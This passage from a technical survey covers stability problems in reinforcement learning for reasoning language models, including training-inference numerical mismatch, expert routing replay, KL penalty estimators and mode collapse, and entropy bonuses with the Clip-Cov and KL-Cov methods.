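Another approach is to reduce the mismatch itself. Ring-Zero kept most of the model in BF16 but used 32-bit numbers for the two softmax-related calculations where exponentiation magnifies errors. These are the attention softmax, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and the output layer, which produces the logits. Tang and colleagues report that this removed sudden spikes in the loss and closed the numerical gap between the programs. The comparison of importance ratios doesn't show how much of the final stability came from this change.

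*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 uses three more bits for precision, so the steps between its values are one-eighth the size. Between 16 and 32, each step is about 0.016 instead of 0.125. For the token with probability 0.01, an error of one step would give a ratio of 1.016 instead of 1.132.

FP16 pays for this with a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Loss scaling deals with the problem in three steps:

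1. The training program multiplies the loss by a large factor S before calculating gradients, which makes every gradient S times larger.
2. It divides the gradients by S before updating the weights.
3. It lowers S as soon as a gradient becomes too large for the format, and raises S again after a number of steps without such an overflow.

Common training software already includes loss scaling, so switching to FP16 usually takes one setting or a few lines of code. The argument for finer precision still holds, and Ring-Zero's use of 32-bit numbers supports it. But FP16 only reduces rounding errors, so the programs may still disagree.

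### Different experts for the same token

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small numerical difference can have a much larger effect. At each layer, a router scores a set of small subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change which expert receives the token. If the sampling program uses experts 2 and 7 for a token and the training program uses 2 and 5, the training program calculates the token's probability with partly different weights.

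This can happen at every layer. If the choice of expert changed for 0.1% of tokens in each of 60 layers, about 6% of tokens would pass through a different expert in at least one layer.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. The sampling program records which experts it chose, and the training program reuses those choices. This removes the disagreement between the two programs, even when a run makes only one update per batch. An earlier form of replay had no effect in that case because it copied choices only within the training program, from its first pass over the rollouts to its later updates.

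R3 has held up well in practice. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this kind of replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a current training system, includes R3 but notes that the records take a lot of storage and data transfer. Each record stores a 32-bit number for every expert choice, so a 32,000-token response from a model with 60 layers and 8 experts per token needs about 61 megabytes, and 8,192 such rollouts need about half a terabyte.

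*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* points out that replay also makes the training program optimise a slightly different policy from the one the model would normally follow, because the program has to use the recorded experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the gradients. In the example, expert 7 learns from the token and expert 5 does not, even if the router now prefers expert 5. Replay also leaves other numerical differences in place, so it complements precision fixes and ratio corrections rather than replacing them.

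Both Ring-Zero models are mixtures of experts, so changes in which experts they use may have contributed to their mismatch. Tang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in precision and in the programs' numerical routines.

### Exact agreement and its cost

The most thorough remedy is to make both programs produce probabilities that are identical to the last bit. Developers have to make every choice that affects rounding the same in both programs. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) does this with a shared specification for the numerical routines, number formats and order of additions.

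Work at Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make a sampling program give the same result regardless of which other requests it handled at the same time, but with a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%. This still did not guarantee that the sampling program would agree with a separate training program.

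In October 2026, the vLLM project reported exact agreement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, meaning that the sampling and training programs gave every sampled token the same log-probability. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling throughput fell by 8.7%, so the same rollouts took about 9.5% longer. In the 32-billion-parameter Skywork run, where sampling took 223 of 309 hours, the same slowdown would have added about 21 hours. The figures come from different models and hardware, but exact agreement clearly slows sampling much less than it used to.

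These results weaken Ryabinin's September 2026 argument that eliminating the mismatch slows sampling too much. Ryabinin's correction is still useful when a team deliberately runs the sampling program at lower precision than the training program, because the mismatch can't be fully eliminated in that case.

### Asynchronous training and policy lag

If the two programs agree exactly and take turns using the same weights, there is no gap between them, but taking turns wastes time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) notes that one batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the processors reserved for training sit idle. Asynchronous training runs both programs at once, so the training program learns from rollouts produced by older weights. The policy lag is the number of versions between those weights and the current ones.

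The importance ratio now combines two effects:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{sample}}^{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{sample}}^{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor comes from policy lag and the second from the mismatch. Suppose the sampling program recorded a probability of 0.0113 for a token, the training program would have given it 0.010 at the time, and learning has since raised that to 0.012. The factors are 1.2 and 0.885, and their product is 1.06. The two effects mostly cancel, so both the real change in the policy and the numerical error are hard to detect from the ratio.

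Shen and colleagues report that the lag factor changes smoothly and that uncapped importance sampling can control it. The mismatch factor fluctuates, and importance sampling does not remove its effect. They describe REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact that first makes the programs agree exactly and then applies uncapped importance sampling. It trained stably for 20,000 updates and could learn at a policy lag of 64. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with the same exact agreement.

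The method ran at a lag of 64 on tasks where the model uses tools, and at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematical reasoning. The result is strong evidence that a long run need not break down numerically, but it does not show that a base model would keep exploring for 20,000 updates.

Without exact agreement, high policy lag is harder to manage. *Stable Asynchrony* finds that capping or discarding large importance weights can keep training stable at low lag but not reliably at high lag. Training with its own method, which controls the noise in the updates, stayed stable at a lag of 128. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), GSPO combined with R3 scored 34.0 at a lag of 1 and 33.1 at a lag of 8. R3's replay may have helped, but the paper says its results do not establish a single cause.

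### Numerical crash or lost exploration?

Collapsed entropy can mean that the model has become too certain, that numerical errors have damaged it, or both. The mechanisms suggest several ways to tell these apart:

| Check | Loss of exploration | Numerical crash |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the programs at the same weights | Small and steady, or shrinking | Widens |
| Reward | Levels off | Falls sharply after progress |
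| Rollouts | Similar to each other but usually readable | Often wrong or garbled, even on questions the model used to solve |
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint with exact agreement | Entropy still falls | The crash disappears or comes much later |

The gap is the most useful routine signal. A rounding error barely changes the ratio of a token whose probability is close to 1, so the gap should shrink if the model is only becoming more certain. If the gap widens while entropy falls, numerical trouble is more likely. Teams need to measure the gap with the same weights in both programs, because policy lag would otherwise look like mismatch.

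A widening gap does not prove that rounding started the instability. Removing the KL penalty from a Ring-Zero test run also widened the gap, so a policy that drifts too far may itself contribute to it. Restarting from a checkpoint and changing only the numerical agreement is a better test, although a single restart could differ by chance.

If the gap between the sampling and training programs' probabilities is the problem, a further test can locate its source. At Google, Zhang and colleagues have the sampling program recompute the probabilities for each finished response in a single pass. If the new probabilities differ from those it recorded while generating the response, that points to a fault within the sampling program. If they differ from the training program's, that points to a mismatch between the two programs. With this method and other changes, they got the probabilities to match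 exactly on 64 of Google's TPU processors.

It is important to diagnose the failure correctly because a fix for one can make the other worse. For example, raising the upper clipping limit helps preserve unlikely tokens, but the two programs differ most on those tokens.

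## Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

A KL penalty can keep a training run from drifting until it crashes, but it is less effective at keeping a model's solutions varied. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Ring-Zero both used one, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO left it out.

### How GRPO estimates the penalty

The exact divergence is an average over every response the model could write, so training programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. If r is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the two common estimators are

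$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r$$

GRPO uses K₃. Both estimators have the correct average, because r averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy, and K₃ usually fluctuates less.

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. K₁ is 0.41 for the likely token and −1.39 for the rarer one, while k₃ is 0.07 and 1.61, respectively. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.226, which is the exact KL divergence.

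Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. The policy affects the divergence both through the estimate for each token and through which tokens it samples. For a single token, the full gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb E\big[\nabla K\big]+\mathbb E\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

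GRPO puts the KL estimate in the loss, so the software computes only the first term. PPO traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, which gives only the second term. In the example, a correct update should raise the rarer token's logit by 0.16 (times β and the step size), because the policy uses this token less than the reference model does. The table shows the actual change to the logit alongside the results when Shah and colleagues trained language models on MATH.

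| Estimator and placement | Push on the rarer token's logit | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ in the reward | +0.16 | Stable |
| K₁ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K₃ in the reward | −0.14 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K₃ in the loss (GRPO) | +0.30 | Stable |

Using the K₃ estimator of KL divergence as a penalty in the reward can discourage a token that the policy already uses too rarely, because K₃ is positive whether the policy uses a token more or less often than the reference model does. Using the K₁ estimator in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise.

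GRPO's version pushes the right way but follows a different divergence. The intended penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's outputs. In the loss, K₃ instead produces the gradient of the forward KL divergence for each token, which averages over the reference model's choices:

$$D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)},\qquad D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

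The difference matters most for tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. If the rarer token's probability falls to 0.001, the reverse KL gradient raises its logit by only 0.0065, compared with 0.40 for the forward KL gradient. However, nearly all of that larger increase comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains the token, so GRPO's penalty can't bring the token back if the policy never samples it.

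*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that different KL penalties need when the rollouts come from an older policy. For GRPO's estimator, the correction is to multiply each token's estimate by its importance ratio. The ratio is 1 at the first update, but its gradient is not zero and supplies the missing term. Zhang and colleagues report up to six percentage points more accuracy than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. Their method also includes truncated importance sampling and regular updates to the reference policy, so the gain may not come from the corrected penalty.

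Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using fresh rollouts. Putting K₁ in the reward worked better for both models. For Qwen with β = 0.05, it scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the relative differences were 16% and 4%. They tested β from 0.05 to 1, at least 50 times the 0.001 that DeepSeek used, so the choice of estimator might matter less in a typical zero RL run.

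### Placement and response length

DeepSeek-AI had another reason to keep the penalty out of the reward. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so a penalty on every token adds up over a response. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that this may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from getting longer.

If the KL estimate averages 0.05 per token, it adds up to 50 over 1,000 tokens and 500 over 10,000. With β = 0.001, subtracting the penalty from the reward lowers the shorter response's reward by 0.05 and the longer one's by 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer. When the penalty is added to the loss instead, it pulls the probabilities at each position towards the reference model but does not encourage shorter responses.

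Shah and colleagues' experiments hardly test this argument, because their main runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limit. A reward penalty that works well for short answers could work poorly when a base model still has to learn to reason at length.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one question, write R(y) for the reward of response y. With an exact reverse KL penalty, training maximises

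$$\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every π(y) equals the same constant λ:

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\lambda$$

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

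The policy π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses by dividing their optimal probabilities, which removes Z:

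$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The table shows what this means for a question that the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a correct answer grow | Accuracy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 22% |
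| 0.1 | About 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits | Practically 100% |

At β = 0.001, the penalty barely limits accuracy at the optimum. Large values of β do limit it, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that performance fell as β increased.

Under the optimal policy, two equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. The penalty can therefore preserve existing variety but can't add to it.

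*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every response keeps a nonzero probability, provided the reference model gives it one. This guarantee is weak when rewards differ, because the probability can still be far too small for the model ever to sample the response.

Even a minor difference in a secondary reward can outweigh a small KL penalty. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* combined β = 0.001 with a reward for the share of words in the target language. If two correct responses have shares of 100% and 99%, the optimal policy, ignoring GRPO's normalisation, multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An actual run may stop far from this optimum.

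Without a KL penalty, no single policy is best. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same reward, however it divides probability among them. In a simplified model of Dr. GRPO, the correct solution that is most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. Since the reward does not favour that solution over other correct ones, the concentration comes from the updates themselves.

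### How a small penalty affects training

A policy can lose much of its variety before it gets near the optimum. In the earlier example, strategies A and B are both correct and start at odds of 2:1. The optimum keeps those odds at any β above zero, but the ordinary policy gradient widens them to about 4:1 by the time the model is 99% accurate.

At that point, another small policy-gradient update widens the gap between the logits of A and B by 0.0059 times the step size. GRPO's penalty with β = 0.001 narrows it by 0.00029 times the step size, about a twentieth as much. The penalty would outweigh the reward only when fewer than about one answer in 2,000 was wrong. With β = 0.1, it would already be five times as strong as the reward. More generally, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which a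 KL penalty does not remove and can counter only with careful tuning.

Even a small KL coefficient β can affect how a run develops. When every rollout in a group is correct, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty contributes a gradient for that question. The penalty can then counter changes in the model's answers to that question caused by training on other questions, which updates the same weights. This effect grows as the model solves more of its training problems.

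GRPO's estimator can also make the KL penalty strong even when its coefficient is small. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.0004, their ratio, r, is 1,000. With β = 0.001, the penalty on that token has about the same weight as an advantage of 1. The penalty is therefore weak while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it can be strong when the policy samples a token that it now gives far less probability than the reference model does.

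Normalised advantages make the calculation less exact. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward difference of 1 becomes 2 when half the rollouts are correct and about 4.1 when one of 16 is. A nominal β of 0.1 then acts like 0.05 in the first case and 0.024 in the second. Because this factor changes as the model improves, no fixed value of β in the formula describes a whole GRPO run. Equally rewarded answers still get equal advantages, so normalisation doesn't favour either of them.

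### What happens when the reference model changes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used β = 0.001 and replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Its 10,400 steps therefore covered 26 such periods. If each period reached its optimum, the policy after n periods would be

$$\pi_n(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the base model. Ten periods with β = 0.1 would have the same optimum as a single period with β = 0.01. Resets thus weaken the tie to the base model.

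Resetting the reference model can also make lost variety permanent. If the odds between two correct strategies have moved from 2:1 to 4:1 by the time of a reset, the penalty then tends to preserve 4:1 instead of pulling the odds back towards 2:1. Frequent resets make sense for controlling sudden drift, but a fixed reference model is better for retaining the base model's range of solutions.

### Training with and without the penalty

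The clearest evidence for the KL penalty in zero RL comes from Ring-Zero. Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter base model with and without it. Without the penalty, the gap between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. Adding the penalty kept the gap under control and prevented the entropy collapse, and the reward improved steadily.

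The main Ring-Zero runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001 and reset the reference model every 400 steps. The team dropped the penalty after self-distillation because the model already had a strong starting point and the penalty would restrict further exploration. Training remained stable and accuracy kept rising. The penalty was therefore no longer necessary at this stage, although it had been essential early in training. However, the team had also changed the loss.

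In the Skywork-OR1 project, which trained distilled reasoning models, He and colleagues found that the KL penalty held back gains later in training. It probably did so by pulling the policy back towards an earlier, weaker reference model. NVIDIA's ProRL project, which trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for a long time, kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference model.

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project that trained base models directly, all left out the KL penalty. The DAPO team reasoned that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long solutions. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, argued that the penalty matters less when a rule checks the answers, because its traditional purpose is to keep a model close to the kind of text that a learned reward model can score reliably. Leaving it out also saves the computation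 and memory that the reference model needs.

These successful runs show that zero RL can work without a KL penalty, but not what the penalty would have done in the same setup. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with the penalty, but DeepSeek-AI reported no matching run without it, so the penalty's effect there is also unclear.

In a controlled comparison of asynchronous training, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Runs without a penalty were unstable, while K₁ in the reward and K₃ in the loss both stabilised training. The same held for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10. The other two versions of the penalty remained unstable, so adding a KL term helps only if its gradient points in a useful direction.

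### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Some researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it can favour a single peak of a distribution, and forward KL "mass-covering", because it penalises a model for missing any peak. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that reverse KL pushes a policy towards a single solution and proposes mass-covering penalties instead.

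GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match two separate peaks, so minimising reverse KL fits it to one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, and in principle it can learn to do so with either divergence.

They also derive the optimum for reward maximisation with a forward KL penalty:

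$$\pi^*_{\text{forward}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference odds, so changing the direction of the penalty does not favour rare correct answers. It does change how much probability remains on worse answers. For a question that the reference model gets right half the time, with β = 0.1, the forward optimum leaves about 5% on wrong answers and the reverse optimum about 0.005%.

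*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward penalty can also end in near-total concentration on one strategy. If the best strategy has reference probability p and earns at least Δ more reward than any other, the others together keep at most

$$\frac{\beta(1-p)}{\Delta}$$

With β = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, that is at most 1%. The result doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards, for which Δ is zero.

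GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. This fits the paper's title, but the optimum alone explains it only if the base model almost never wrote the other number. Otherwise, the penalty should have preserved some of both, and the collapse must have happened before training reached the optimum.

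Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rarer correct answers a bonus. It picks the correct answer z that the reference model considers most likely and changes the reward of every other correct answer y to

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus cancels the difference in reference probability, so all correct answers become equally likely at the optimum. Many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. MARA also improved most measures of variety in a chat experiment. In long reasoning, though, a correct response could earn the bonus for rare wording or rambling without using a different method, and the experiments did not include long mathematical solutions.

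*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to a target that favours high rewards, and that GRPO's reference penalty does not stop the policy from settling on one mode. It proposes approximating a forward KL objective within each group. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that maximising the objective is exactly equivalent to minimising reverse KL only when training includes the KL penalty, so the argument does not directly explain collapse in runs like DAPO's, which omit it.

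In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues also attribute lost diversity to reverse KL. Their target distribution is the starting model's, with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of correct ones unchanged. The optimal policy also approaches this distribution as β approaches zero. The dispute is therefore partly about how training approaches a target, since a model can lose diversity during training even when the objective's optimum is varied.

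### Experiments with mass-covering penalties

Li and colleagues tested their proposal by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries. They first sampled eight answers to each training question from the starting model. For questions with at least six correct answers, they added a penalty based on forward KL or Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. They used ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty for the rest.

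The table shows pass@16 on Bird and on Spider, a second set of database questions. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64, to measure how well the model retained skills it had not practised.

| Training method | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
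| DAPO | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on solved questions | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS divergence on solved questions | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Reverse KL preserved variety about as well as forward KL on Bird, but the mass-covering methods did much better on Spider and mathematics. They also did not lose accuracy on Bird, where the share of questions that the model solved with its single most likely answer rose from 42.4% to 60.4% with forward KL and 62.8% with JS divergence, compared with 58.5% with GRPO.

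Another possible reason, besides the direction of the divergence, is that the new methods apply the penalty only to questions the model already solves, using correct answers sampled from the starting model before training. Forward KL then works much like supervised training on the model's own earlier solutions. Unlike GRPO's penalty, it can restore a solution even if the current policy never samples it.

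When Li and colleagues used every question for both reinforcement learning and the JS penalty, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model. But the share of questions solved with the most likely answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Limiting the penalty to the 692 questions answered correctly in all eight attempts gave a better balance, with a pass@16 of 73.5% and 61.4% of questions solved with the most likely answer.

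The method also helped in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@k over seven tests was 70.7% with JS divergence and 70.4% with forward KL, compared with 68.0% with reverse KL and 67.7% with GRPO. For Llama, the two mass-covering methods approached but did not exceed the starting model's 55.1%.

Other evidence favours reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses the divergence of later tokens to adjust the weight of earlier ones, found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematics. Preserving all of the starting model's behaviour also preserves its mistakes, so it may help a weak base model less than one that already solves many of the questions.

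### Why do the results disagree?

The starting model does not neatly separate the successful runs with a KL penalty from those without one:

| Starting model | Trained well without a penalty | Kept the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Ring-Zero's first phase |
| Already trained to reason | Skywork-OR1, JustRL, Ring-Zero's later phases | ProRL |

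Run length alone doesn't explain the pattern either. A longer run makes a penalty more useful because drift has more time to build up, but it also makes an old reference model more restrictive. Yet JustRL trained stably without a penalty for more steps than the first phase of the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model. Resetting the reference model could explain why a penalty helped ProRL but hindered Skywork-OR1, though the two projects differ in other ways.

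Off-policy updates are a better explanation for some of the crashes, since Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilised training on old rollouts. But Ring-Zero and DAPO both made 16 updates per batch, so the number of updates can't explain why only Ring-Zero needed the penalty. Ring-Zero's objective keeps tokens that DAPO's clip would remove, so the penalty may have provided a restraint that DAPO already had from clipping.

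Numerical mismatch between the sampling and training programs probably contributed too. Tang and colleagues could train without the penalty only after self-distillation had reduced the mismatch. The penalty may have prevented small numerical errors from growing into a crash by keeping the policy from drifting. Repeating the comparison with programs that agree exactly would show how much of the penalty's benefit remains.

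## Can entropy be kept up directly without producing noise?

A training objective can keep entropy up by rewarding it directly, but this does not guarantee useful exploration. Entropy measures only how widely a model spreads its probability, so it can rise whether the model gives more probability to a second method or to nonsense.

### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds the policy's average next-token entropy to the ordinary training objective:

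$$\mathcal J_{\text{bonus}}(\theta)=\mathcal J(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi_\theta)$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Raising the logit of token v changes entropy at the rate −π_v(log π_v + ℋ), where π_v is the token's probability and ℋ is the current entropy. The bonus therefore lowers the logits of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones, even when the unlikely tokens make no sense in context.

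Suppose a model at one position gives a probability of 0.90 to the natural next token and 0.09 to a token that begins a different method. It spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there.

| Tokens | Total probability | Contribution to entropy | Combined push on logits (times α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural next word | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Useful alternative | 0.09 | 0.22 | +0.17 |
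| 100,000 senseless tokens | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.16 |

Together, the senseless tokens get almost as much upward push as the useful alternative. The push on each one is tiny, but a network computes all its logits from shared weights, so one change can raise thousands of them at once. Spreading probability across these tokens can also raise entropy much further. Two equally likely words have an entropy of 0.69, while 100,000 equally likely tokens have 11.5.

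Even a small chance of sampling a senseless token at each position matters in a long response. If that chance is 0.01%, about 90% of 1,000-token responses have no senseless tokens. If it is 0.1%, only 37% have none. This increase adds less than 0.02 to the average entropy, so the damage could begin before anything unusual appears in the training log.

Experiments with fixed coefficients show that the usable range is narrow. The last column combines runs from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (0.001 and 0.002) and Xu and colleagues (0.01).

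| α | He and colleagues, partly trained 7B Skywork model | Cui and colleagues, base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Entropy falls towards zero | Little effect | – |
| 0.0005 | Entropy explodes | – | – |
| 0.001 | Entropy explodes | Little effect | Collapse eases |
| 0.002 | – | – | Entropy keeps rising late in training |
| 0.005 | Entropy explodes | Entropy stable, accuracy no better | – |
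| 0.01 | Entropy explodes soonest | Entropy explodes | Entropy surges after about 400 steps |

None of the five values worked for the Skywork model. The right value also depends on the data. When He and colleagues trained on two sets of mathematics problems with α = 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily with one set and rose steadily with the other.

The run by Xu and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the added entropy can be noise. Response length rose sharply along with entropy after 400 steps. At its best checkpoint, the model averaged 47.8% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for standard GRPO. Useful variety should have helped most when the model had many attempts, but with 32 attempts per problem it solved only 50.1% of AIME 2024, compared with 59.8% for GRPO.

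Groups with identical rewards make the balance harder to keep, because they give no reward signal but the entropy bonus still acts on them. He and colleagues therefore leave these groups out of each batch.

### A coefficient that follows a target

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that adjusts itself. They choose a target entropy ℋ* and compare it with the current entropy ℋ_k at each training step k:

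$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k,&\mathcal H_k\le\mathcal H^*\\0,&\mathcal H_k>\mathcal H^*\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta,&\mathcal H_k<\mathcal H^*\\c_k-\Delta,&\mathcal H_k>\mathcal H^*\end{cases}$$

The coefficient c starts at zero. The team set the target entropy at 0.2 and the adjustment step Δ at 0.005. A fixed coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode in the same project, but a coefficient this large is safer here because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target.

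The rule can still overshoot. After entropy has been below the target for ten steps, c is 0.05. Two steps with entropy above the target lower c only to 0.04, so the next small dip triggers a strong bonus.

Entropy had collapsed in the setup with four updates per batch. The adaptive coefficient prevented the collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable, and He and colleagues recommend the method only for one or two updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. Adjusting the bonus's strength doesn't change which tokens it favours.

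The accuracy gain may also be small. In *Revisiting Entropy*, the same kind of control raised average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues restrain the few tokens that contribute most to the drop in entropy, rather than adding an entropy bonus to the objective. They find these tokens with the covariance score described earlier, which subtracts the batch averages from a token's log-probability and advantage and multiplies the two differences.

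The two methods treat high-scoring tokens differently:

- **Clip-Cov** picks tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. It removes about one token in 5,000.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises the policy for moving away from the version that sampled them. It applies to one token in 500 for a 7-billion-parameter model and one in 5,000 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

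KL-Cov needs several updates per batch to have any effect. At the first update, the policy is still the one that sampled the tokens, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero.

Judging by their scores, the tokens in Clip-Cov's range are mostly unlikely ones in wrong responses, although the theory suggests that these methods hold back likely tokens in correct responses. If average entropy is 0.3, the average log-probability is −0.3. A token's log-probability can't exceed zero, so a likely token is at most 0.3 above average. With eight rollouts, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a likely token in a correct response scores at most about 0.8. A token with probability 0.02 in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 scores 3.6. Removing such unlikely tokens from the update prevents it from suppressing them.

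Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this reading. In their trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70–99% of the positive covariance in failed responses, but 5–18% in successful ones.

Cui and colleagues compared their methods with GRPO and with DAPO's higher clipping limit. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
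|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

The larger model's AIME 2024 score rose from 21.8% to 36.8% with KL-Cov. However, all these runs made eight updates per batch, which tends to speed up the loss of entropy.

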